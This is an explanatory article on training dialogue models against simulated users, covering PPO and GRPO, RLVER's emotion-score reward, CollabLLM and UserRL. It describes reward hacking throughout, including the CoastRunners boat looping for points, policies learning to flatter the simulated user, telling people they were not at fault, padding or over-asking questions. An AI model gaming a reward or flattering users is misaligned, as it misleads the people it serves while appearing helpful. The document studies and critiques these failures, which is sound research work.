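# Simulated users as a source of reward in dialogue training, and whether varied users prevent reward hacking

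## Training a model by conversation with simulated users

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers use simulated users to train other language models for dialogue. The model being trained, called the policy, plays the assistant and talks with the simulated user for several turns. Each complete conversation, or episode, receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward in later episodes.

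A known risk of this method is that the policy may learn what earns reward from simulated users without benefiting real ones. Designers often respond by training with many simulated users who differ in character and in what they want, so that no single trick works on all of them. How well this works depends on the kind of variety. Simulated users can differ in how they write and react (behavioural diversity) or in what they reward (preference diversity), and the evidence supports different conclusions about the two.

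### Why whole conversations, and why simulated ones

Chat assistants have mostly learned from single replies. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for each reply on its own. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes assistants passive. In its example, a user wants to write an engaging article. The assistant drafts a decent introduction, then a decent conclusion, and gets a high reward for each, but the two may not fit together. Asking about the article's tone might have served the user better, but the benefit would appear only several turns later.

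*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, giving the full instructions either in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models guessed early at what the user wanted, built on the guess and did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation. The simulated users in the 2025 benchmark were passive and let wrong assumptions stand, and performance recovered substantially once a mediating model rewrote the users' messages to match what they meant. The 39% figure describes models of early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones, but the dispute is still relevant because it shows that a policy's measured weakness can depend on how the simulated user behaves.

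Recorded conversations cannot supply the user's replies during training, because each recorded reply answers what an earlier assistant wrote. Once the policy writes something different, the log contains no reply to it. The telephone booking systems of twenty years ago already had this problem. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions one research group whose system could be in about $10^{87}$ different dialogue states, when annotated collections typically held about a thousand dialogues.

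Real people could write the user's messages, but training needs too many conversations. The training set-up in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) runs eight conversations on each of 16 tasks, or 128 conversations for a single batch. By comparison, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, recruited 283 people for their entire study of three assistants. A person also cannot have the same conversation eight times without remembering the earlier ones. Training on real people could also harm them, because a policy improves by trying things out, and early in training some of what it tries will be bad advice. Suh and colleagues give the safety risk of exposing people to undertrained models as one reason for simulation.

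### The training loop

Suh and colleagues describe the loop in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the policy's reply. Before it replies, the policy sees the conversation so far, which is its observation:

$$o_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t)$$

The reply is the action. The policy draws it from a probability distribution, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The simulated user then writes the next message,

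$$u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t, z),$$

and the policy faces a new observation. In this vocabulary the user is the transition function, the rule that carries the environment from one state to the next. The episode ends when the simulated user produces an end marker or the conversation reaches a maximum length. Suh and colleagues stop after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots.

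The symbol $z$ denotes the user's intent, which is what the user wants from the conversation. The simulated user acts on this intent, but the policy never sees it. For example, the user may want a shorter email but open by asking only whether the email "reads well". The policy then has to ask what the user wants or guess. Designers often add a persona, a description of the user's character and habits, which the policy does not see either.

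In *MIMESIS* (2026), as in most current work, only the policy learns. The simulated user's weights stay frozen, and the training update applies to the words the policy wrote. The policy can therefore affect what the user says only through its own replies, and it faces a partner with stable habits over thousands of episodes.

### Environment, source of reward, examiner

A simulated user can do three different jobs, and much of the later argument turns on which of them it has.

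When a simulated user serves only as an environment, it supplies the next message, and the reward comes from elsewhere. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, two separate language models judge the finished conversation. Each gives a whole number from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The judges see the user's intent $z$, so they can assess whether the policy addressed it. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight practice environments, including travel booking and a guessing game, in which a language model writes the user's answers and fixed rules decide whether the policy has completed the task. Under these rules, pleasing the user without completing the task does not raise the reward. The persuasion exercise is an exception, because the policy succeeds by changing the simulated user's mind.

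A simulated user is a source of reward when the model is trained to improve that user's reaction. In RLVER, a system from 2025, the simulated user reports how it feels after each reply, and this report sets the reward. Because the simulated user both talks with the model and grades it, anything that influences the user can also change the reward.

Simulated users can also test a policy after training, which is useful because studies with people are slow and hard to reproduce. *SimulatorArena* tested whether simulated users can replace people in these studies, using 909 annotated conversations between people and language models on maths tutoring and document writing. Simulated users given a profile of a person's background and message style came close to matching the human judgments. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) lists another use, producing synthetic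 conversations as training text, which need not involve a reward.

### How a reward changes the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, whereas supervised learning trains it to copy correct answers. Nobody can write down the correct reply in the middle of a conversation before the rest has happened, but people can more easily judge whether a conversation ended well. So the policy holds conversations, each conversation receives a reward, and the algorithm makes replies from good conversations more likely and replies from bad ones less likely. The size of each change depends on the advantage, which measures how much better the conversation went than expected.

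Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the older of the two algorithms that matter here. In its usual form a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage $A$ is the difference between what the policy got and what the critic predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a brake on each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a piece of text under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO maximises

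$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm gains nothing by making a successful reply more than 20% likelier in one round. The policy moves in small steps, and fresh conversations follow each one.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the brake and drops the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the policy itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the algorithm to DeepSeek's work on mathematics. GRPO runs several attempts from the same starting point and compares them with one another. For conversation $i$ in a group with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

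$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the policy holds four conversations with a simulated user whose persona and intent stay the same, and they earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the rewards differ from it by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The average squared difference is 0.05, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm then raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in the first two conversations, more strongly in the first, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other two.

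The plain version of GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same signal, so a useful question at turn two and a bit of flattery at turn four of the best conversation both get +1.34. Qian and colleagues tried giving different turns different signals, and found that this mattered less than how they computed the score for the whole conversation.

Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If the four rewards had been 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the advantages would have been exactly the same. When nothing else separates the conversations in a group, a simulated user's slight and arbitrary preference for warm closing lines can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in help would. Scaling also gives stern and generous users equal influence, since each conversation is compared only with others held with the same user. If a simulated user's rewards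 never vary, the policy learns nothing from that user. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point about mathematical problems, where a group with identical results has advantages of zero.

### Reward hacking

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why a conversation scored well, so a policy can raise its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example, a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

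Choosing the reward more carefully reduces such failures, but only up to a mathematical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Across all policies that act with some randomness, as language models do, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant and so measures nothing. Unhackable pairs in which neither function is constant do exist when the set of possible policies is finite. In practice, a conversational reward therefore has to be judged by the policies that training is likely to reach, and varied users might change which ones those are.

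### Simulated users before language models

Reward hacking against simulated users predates modern language models. In the late 1990s, researchers began building statistical user simulators for systems that booked flights or found restaurants. The earliest simulators predicted the user's next move only from the system's last one. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) then showed how to treat a dialogue as a sequence of decisions with a penalty attached, so that an algorithm could learn the system's side of the conversation.

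In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which they and others trained dialogue strategies on three user models and tested each strategy on all three. This was an early instance of cross-simulator evaluation, the testing of a policy with simulated users other than those it trained with. A strategy trained on a poor user model did well with that model but failed with better ones. Researchers had missed this problem because they ordinarily tested on the same user model they trained with. Even the better strategies exploited a flaw in the simulated users, which had no realistic limit on their cooperation. The strategies asked for departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once, and the simulated users answered everything.

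Training with a simulated user can produce a system that works with real people. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, described a simulated user with a goal and a stack of things left to say. If the user wanted a central bar with beer and the system offered a wine bar, the user put a correction on top of the stack. The system trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, earning 20 points for success and losing one point per turn. When 40 people then tried the system, it found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. The task was narrow, and anyone could check whether the system had succeeded. A later design, described in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), kept such an agenda to decide what the user says but used a neural network to phrase it.

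Language models removed most of the manual work of simulating users, but they made the simulators harder to inspect and control. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model can now simulate users across many tasks and domains, and that a written instruction can replace large amounts of user data. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how an agenda-based simulator follows explicit rules about which moves are allowed, which a designer can inspect. A language model has no such explicit rules, and *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns that it may draw on knowledge that the people it imitates lack, stray from its instructions, or behave differently after a version change.

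Using a language model as the simulated user also changed the reward. An agenda-based simulator could check whether a specific goal was met, such as finding a bar that serves beer. A language model can judge any conversation, including one about grief or a quarrel with a friend, where no rule defines success, and developers can use its judgment as the reward.

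## How a simulated user's feelings become a reward

In July 2025, a team at the Chinese company Tencent released RLVER, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains a small open model to give emotional support. A simulated user describes a problem, such as a bad day at work, and the model earns more reward the better the user reports feeling at the end. Later studies of reward hacking rerun this system and test the models it produced.

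### The script behind each user

The simulated users come from SAGE, a framework the Tencent team first built to test models. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the simulated user a "sentient agent". The term describes a role in which a language model writes down what a person with a certain character and history would feel. The method works the same whether or not the model feels anything.

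Each simulated user in SAGE has a persona, a background, a conversation goal and a hidden intention. SAGE draws three character traits, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age, and a language model then invents a matching name, job, hobbies and way of speaking. The model next writes the background, a story based on a topic and the hidden intention. The story covers what happened, who came into conflict and what the person has already tried. All users seeking support have the same conversation goal, which is to have a heart-to-heart talk and come away satisfied. The hidden intention is narrower and differs between users, who may hint at it but not reveal it.

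The background also contains rules for which kinds of reply will raise this user's mood and which will lower it. The model that writes the script sets these rules before any conversation starts. The script, which the policy never sees, therefore determines much of what will earn reward.

RLVER has 500 of these users for training and another 100 for testing. Both sets cover the same eight hidden intentions, in nearly equal numbers:

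| What the user privately wants | Training users |
|---|---|
| To hear that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and personal growth | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy instead of simple comfort | 64 |
| Someone who listens while they pour out their feelings | 63 |
| To understand why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with their current difficulties | 58 |
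| Sincere praise for something specific they did | 57 |

Of the 500 training users, 250 want reflection, analysis, explanation or advice. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) classify 24.6% as validation-seeking, which equals the combined share of users who want to hear they were not at fault and users who want praise.

### From a reply to a number

The simulated user handles each reply in two steps. In the first, the language model answers a fixed series of questions: what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the user's purpose and hidden intention, what the user is now thinking, and how the user feels about it. Finally, it gives a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the emotion score.

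In the second step, the model writes the user's next message based on its own earlier answers, the conversation so far and the range the new score falls in. The user is warm if the score is from 70 up to 100, neutral from 40 to 70, and irritable or downcast from 10 to 40. The user thanks the policy and says goodbye at 100, and leaves if the score is below 10.

Suppose the simulated user is Dana, a proud, impatient 41-year-old bookkeeper. For months she has done part of a colleague's work, and yesterday he accepted thanks for it in a meeting. Her hidden intention is to understand why he did that. According to her script, her mood rises when a reply offers an explanation and falls when it only consoles her. Her emotion score starts at 40, and she opens by describing the meeting.

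The policy replies that this sounds exhausting and that it is sorry. The simulator scores the reply −3 for consoling without explaining. Dana's score drops to 37, in the irritable band, so her next message is curt. The policy then asks what the colleague said when he was thanked, which earns +4 and brings her to 41. Its third reply suggests that he may have feared for his own job. Dana wanted an explanation like this, so the reply earns +9 and raises her score to 50. The fourth reply drops the subject and praises her patience. The simulator rates it as pleasant but beside the point and gives +5. Six more replies mix explanations with compliments and add 27 points. The conversation reaches its limit of ten replies with the score at 82, so the reward is 0.82.

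Real examples show changes of similar size. Zhang and colleagues print four models' first replies to a user whose score starts at 40 and who complains that something feels missing at lively events. GPT-4o suggested in a few sentences that the user might be longing for a deeper connection, and the score rose to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" and then a general set of exercises, and the score rose to 45. DeepSeek-R1 advised looking out for exciting moments, which lowered the score to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost three times as much as GPT-4o and compared the feeling to an incomplete chain of logic in its own data, which lowered the score to 30.

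Because every reply adds to or subtracts from a running score, the reward for the whole conversation is a sum. Write $e_0$ for the starting score, $e_T$ for the score after the last reply, and $\Delta_t$ for the change after reply $t$. Then

$$R = \frac{e_T}{100}, \qquad e_T = e_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t, \qquad -10 \le \Delta_t \le 10.$$

Starting from 40, the policy needs at least six replies to reach 100, even if each earns the maximum. Over ten replies, it needs an average of +6. (Wang and colleagues give a limit of ten turns in their account of the experiments but eight in their list of settings. With eight, the average would be +7.5.) A high reward therefore requires a run of replies that the user likes. A reply that the user dislikes, such as an unwelcome truth, raises the final reward only if it helps later replies in the same conversation gain more points than it lost. The reward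 cannot include anything that a person might come to appreciate a week later.

The sum also weights all points equally, so Dana's 5 points for irrelevant praise count as much as 5 points for insight. Her 9 points for the explanation came from a guess about a man the policy has no information about. The simulator's questions cover how well a reply fits what the user wants, but none separately covers whether the reply is true.

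### The policy and its training

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights and no special training in emotional support. The simulated user runs on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. The policy is told that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. So raising the user's mood is part of the policy's stated task as well as the source of its reward.

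Wang and colleagues trained four variants, using PPO or GRPO, each with and without a thinking step. The policy holds one conversation per scenario with PPO and four with GRPO. In the thinking variants, the policy must write a short plan before every reply, covering how the user might feel and what approach to take. It must put the plan between two markers, and it gets no reward if it leaves them out.

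The thinking and non-thinking variants received different instructions, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Both sets of instructions call for a casual tone, but only those for the non-thinking variants also call for brief replies with interjections and allow loose grammar.

### Results

The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, averages the final emotion score over the 100 test users. The untrained model scored 13.3, and 76% of its conversations ended with the user below 10. After PPO training with thinking, the model scored 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with the user below 10 fell to 9%, and the share in which the user reached the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%.

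| Variant | Sentient Benchmark | Casual chat | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

Thinking helped under both algorithms, by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. The smaller differences between variants deserve some caution, because the choice of conversations and training stage may be enough to change the ranking. GRPO with thinking reached the highest score, 83.8, in a sample of 30 test conversations that Wang and colleagues followed through training, but it came second on the full benchmark with 72.0.

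Casual chat uses the same kind of simulated user, but the conversations are about everyday subjects instead of troubles. All four variants improved there too, but by much less. PPO with thinking gained 24 points, compared with 66 on the Sentient Benchmark, and 30% of its chats still ended in failure. The gain was specialised to emotional support, where the trained policy beat o3 by 79.2 to 62.7. It lost to o3 on casual chat by 62.1 to 83.0. The strongest commercial models in the comparison, the spring 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored above 79 on both.

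Training did little harm to other skills. Scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points in mathematics (MATH500) and rose by 1.3 to 6.6 points in programming (LiveCodeBench). On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, the thinking variants lost up to 1.8 points and the others gained up to 1.9. These results are good evidence that the policy kept its earlier skills, but they can't show whether it had started to flatter people, because none of the tests involves interacting with a user.

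### Evidence that the policy did not cheat

Wang and colleagues expected a wide range of users to reduce reward hacking, and looked for signs of it in the trained policies. They first checked length, because models that score text often prefer longer answers and a policy can easily learn to pad. The PPO variant with thinking at first wrote less than the one without, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen. For most of training, the GRPO variant with thinking also wrote less than the one without. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned empathy "strategically, not via verbose reward hacking".

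The curves make it unlikely that padding explains the thinking variants' advantage, but padding is only one of many possible hacks. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes dialogue models that gamed a small judge by giving overlong answers, reaffirming details nobody had questioned, asking needless questions and repeating recent turns word for word. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other hacks appeared. A compliment takes only a few words, so a policy could learn to flatter without lengthening its replies.

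Wang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 to label every reply by the kinds of support it contained, such as praise, deep empathy, advice or analysis of the problem. They then tracked how often the policy used each kind and how much the emotion score changed afterwards on average. At the start of training, nearly every kind lowered the score. During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common and began to raise it. In the PPO variant with thinking, deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent. Advice stayed rare, but in that variant its average effect went from −4 points to slightly positive.

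The change in the effect of advice is the best sign of real learning here, because it suggests that the policy got better at giving advice or at judging when it was welcome. The increase in praise is harder to interpret. The paper counts it as progress towards "genuine empathy" and treats advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discouraged. Yet half of the training users wanted advice, analysis, explanation or reflection, and only 57 of the 500 had asked for praise. The published curves pool all users, so they can't show whether praise increased only for those who wanted it. The policy could have produced these curves by learning what each user needs, or just by learning that DeepSeek-V3 responds well to compliments.

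There is some reason to suspect the second. According to an appendix to the paper, the default simulated user is receptive and may respond positively to general encouragement even when a reply misses its goal. Measuring the effect of praise by the change in the emotion score can't settle the question, because that score is the reward whose soundness is in doubt.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user reports that their colleagues and boss did not like an idea raised in a meeting, but never says what the idea was. The PPO variant without thinking eventually tells the user "you've got a solid idea, really sharp stuff", and the user replies that this makes them feel much better. The user's hidden intention was to receive sincere praise, so the policy did well by the rules of the simulation. But asking about the idea first might have helped the user more in their next meeting.

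Wang and colleagues also had a language model score the conversations on depth of empathy, insight into the core issue, crafting solutions, guiding the dialogue and adapting style. All four variants scored higher than the untrained model on all five abilities. Wang and colleagues call this evaluation external and objective, and the judge doesn't play the user. But under its scoring guide, replies score higher if they validate the user's emotions precisely and warmly, and none of the five abilities covers whether the model should have accepted the user's account of events.

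### Is the reward verifiable?

The word "verifiable" in RLVER's name comes from work on mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the policy's answer with a known solution or run its code against tests. A policy may still exploit gaps in the tests, but the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Wang and colleagues argue that the emotion score is similarly verifiable because it follows deterministically from set reasoning steps based on the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They contrast it with learned reward models, which give no reasons for their scores and which policies often exploit. The abstract of the version that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses both "verifiable" and "deterministic".

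This claim is partly right. The questions come in a fixed order, the program adds up the changes, and the thresholds for ending a conversation are explicit. Unlike a reward model that outputs only a number, the simulator also writes down its reasons, so a developer who sees a suspicious jump in the score can read the stated cause.

But the decisive step, choosing a number between −10 and +10, is a language model's judgment, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. If the same input always led to the same number, the score would be repeatable but not necessarily right. For example, a simulator that gave +5 for every compliment would be deterministic and very easy to game. DeepSeek-V3 is a learned neural network, so the emotion score is a learned reward too, though it comes with an explanation. *Echo-N1* (2025), which also trains models for empathetic companionship, more accurately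 classes the task among "non-verifiable problems".

SAGE's emotion score depends heavily on which model plays the user, which would not be true of a check against a known answer. When Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the user, the models they tested scored 46.5 on average. The average was 58.3 with Gemini 2.5 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-4o rewarded shallow reassurance such as "everything will be fine", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to comfort that didn't address the causes of the user's trouble. RLVER's choice of DeepSeek-V3 was therefore sensible, since it was the strictest simulator tested.

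### How well the emotion score tracks human feelings

A reward that nobody can verify may still be useful if it agrees with what people feel. For evidence of this agreement, Wang and colleagues rely on the SAGE paper, which reports that the emotion score correlates strongly with two measures of empathy. The better known is the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire developed for counselling in which clients rate, for example, whether the other person usually understands how they feel. Its correlation with the emotion score was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

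However, the questionnaire was filled in by a model, not by a client or any other person. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the inner thoughts that the simulated user had written during a conversation, and asked it to rate 12 statements as if it were that user. By default DeepSeek-V3 also played the user, so one model wrote the thoughts, set the emotion score and then answered the questionnaire. The other measure, which correlated with the emotion score at 0.79, rated the visible conversation for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. DeepSeek-V3 supplied those ratings too, using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had formulated. The two correlations show that the simulator is consistent with itself. RLVER cites them as proof of "psychological fidelity", but they provide little evidence about people.

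In a smaller check, four human annotators read 100 points in conversations, with the same information the simulator had, and judged whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time, and their majority view matched it in 90% of cases. They agreed with one another less often, 78.5% of the time. They found the simulator's explanations reasonable in about nine cases out of ten.

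This is decent evidence that DeepSeek-V3 plays its part as written. But the annotators also knew the persona and the hidden intention, so they were judging how a scripted character ought to react. An annotator who reads that the character wants to hear they were not at fault will correctly predict that agreement raises the score, but this doesn't show that agreement helps anyone. The annotators were also asked only about the direction of the change, while the reward depends on its size.

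The SAGE study tested existing models, none of which RLVER had yet trained to raise this score. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the simulator scores most highly, including kinds of reply that hardly occurred in the conversations the annotators saw, so agreement measured before training may not hold afterwards.

### One model as trainer and examiner

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in training and, by default, in the test. The 100 test users had new personas and new stories, so the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 shows that the policy did more than memorise its training conversations. It does not show that the policy would do well with a different simulator, let alone with a person. Statistical user simulators had the same problem twenty years ago.

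SAGE offers some grounds for optimism. Zhang and colleagues ranked ten models using four simulators that differ in generosity, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. But none of the models had been trained against any of these simulators. If a policy adapts to the habits of DeepSeek-V3 during training, its score with that simulator may rise faster than its score with the others, and the earlier agreement can't rule this out.

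The comparison with commercial models has the same weakness. PPO with thinking scored within a point of GPT-4o, but only the PPO policy had trained with DeepSeek-V3, the model that simulated the users in the test. Wang and colleagues read the result as near-frontier empathy from a seven-billion-parameter model. A more cautious reading is that the policy became about as good as GPT-4o at getting high scores from DeepSeek-V3 when it plays a person in distress.

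A later test without simulated users found a side effect that the original evaluation had missed. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* gave released RLVER models posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and asked the models to be honest. The three models with usable results were more likely than the untrained model to tell these people they were not at fault.

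## Other ways to draw a reward from a simulated conversation

In RLVER, the reward is an emotion score from the simulated user who takes part in the conversation. Developers can instead base the reward on a second model that reads the transcript, on fixed rules, or on a record of what the conversation achieved. These methods differ in how the reward is assigned and what information is available for assigning it, and a policy can gain the most reward by exploiting whatever the method fails to detect.

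| Where the reward comes from | Who decides | What the decider sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside judge | A language model | The whole conversation and, in some systems, the hidden intent | Whether the advice works |
| Simulated future turns | A reference answer, a length penalty and a judge | The conversation and a few possible next turns | Anything later |
| Rules applied at each turn | A program | Progress on a defined task | How the policy treats the user |
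| A recorded action, such as consent | The simulated user | What the policy tells the user | Whether it is true |
| An added reward for learning about the user | A classifier and a stored answer | The conversation and the user's true type | Whether the policy uses what it learns |
| The final state of a database | A program | The stored records | What the policy tells the user |

Researchers at Microsoft, Salesforce, Google DeepMind, ByteDance and the Chinese delivery company Meituan helped develop these methods. In their experiments, they mostly trained open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These experiments show what the companies are studying, but not how they train the assistants they sell.

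### A judge outside the conversation

A judge with access to the user's intent, like the two that Suh and colleagues use, can be stricter than the simulated user. Dana, the bookkeeper, gave the policy 5 points for irrelevant praise, but such a judge could award no points for that praise.

Some judges have to infer what the user wants. In *Echo-N1*, a language model infers the user's character, preferences and sensitivities from the conversation, and the person who originally annotated the conversation checks these inferences. The team then uses them to train a reward model. During training, the policy earns a point only when its reply beats a reference reply, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and rated 3 out of 5. Such a judge can be wrong about both what the user wants and how well the reply provides it.

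A policy can game a judge by imitating whatever the judge associates with quality. The Echo-N1 team used a second reward model to distinguish human writing from machine writing. When they trained it on isolated sentences, it learned to reward style alone, which led to replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation. The team then added conversations whose last user message they had replaced with one from another conversation, so that the reward model had to check whether the reply made sense.

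Showing the judge the whole conversation closes that gap, but the judge then also sees the user's reactions. If Dana warmly thanks the policy for a compliment, the judge may take her thanks as evidence that the compliment helped.

### Scoring a reply by what could follow it

To reward questions that pay off only later, Wu and colleagues designed CollabLLM to score each reply by simulating the turns that could follow it. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $m$ for the reply, $f$ for the future turns and $g$ for the user's goal. The reward for the reply is the expected score of the longer conversation:

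$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

The score has three parts:

$$R^* = S(\text{answer},\, y_g) - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

$S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running code against tests. $N$ is the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the user has to read and write. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. For code and mathematics, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by half a point. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens.

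To build training data, a model drafts several replies to the same message. For each draft, the program simulates three continuations of up to two turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averages their scores. The best draft becomes the "chosen" reply and a worse one the "rejected" reply. The program then adds the chosen reply and the next simulated turn to the conversation and repeats the process. Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely. In other variants, the policy being trained takes part in the simulation.

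One of the paper's examples shows why future turns matter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. In reply A, the assistant immediately provides code, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't request. In reply B, the assistant asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. A correctness test gives both replies zero, since A's code is wrong and B contains none. After two more simulated turns, B scores much higher because the user's answers lead to correct code.

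The policy, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, improved on all three tasks. The fairest baseline is the same model prompted to be proactive. Compared with that baseline, the strongest DPO variant raised accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of code that passed its tests from 11% to 13%, and the interactivity rating for document writing from 62 to 92 out of 100. But interactivity was also part of the reward, so its increase is weaker evidence of better help than the increases in correct answers.

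Wu and colleagues also tested the policy with 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. The participants held at least eight exchanges and rated the assistant along the way. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users liked its questions, though one said it asked for information they had already given. The study is good evidence that the training also helped with real people, at least for writing. It does not show whether the documents were better by any measure other than the participants' ratings.

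A policy is most likely to game this reward by asking too many questions. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions about short stories, the trained policy asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked in 28% of the clear cases, up from about 10%. Asking questions has another advantage in the document task, because the simulated user's instructions include the finished article used as the reference. The simulated user is told not to copy the article, but a policy that keeps asking may still extract details that a real writer would not yet have.

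### Rules that reward progress at each turn

UserRL uses fixed rules to award points when the policy makes progress, for example by discovering one of a traveller's preferences. Qian and colleagues had to decide how to turn these points into a score for the whole conversation and a signal for each turn.

For the whole conversation, they compared a plain sum with a discounted sum, which gives earlier points more weight:

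$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t.$$

Suppose two conversations in a guessing game each earn a single point, one at turn 2 and the other at turn 12. They tie under the plain sum of rewards, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the quicker one scores 0.90 and the slower one 0.31, so the policy learns to guess sooner.

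Rewarding each turn with its raw points made training collapse. A question that rules out half the possible answers earns no points, so the algorithm treated it as worthless. Qian and colleagues therefore tried giving every turn the same signal, crediting each turn with the points that came after it, and rescaling the points so that no turn received zero. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a related problem in airline tasks, where a much larger penalty for a failed conversation could outweigh the small reward for a database lookup.

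The simplest combination, equal signals for all turns and a discounted total, worked best. Replacing the plain sum with the discounted one raised the average score from 0.508 to 0.565 for the eight-billion-parameter policy and from 0.466 to 0.527 for the four-billion-parameter policy. With the discounted total in place, changing the turn signals changed the score by at most 0.04. These differences are modest, but their direction is the same for both model sizes. The policies were trained with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested with GPT-4o in that role, so they had not merely adapted to one simulator.

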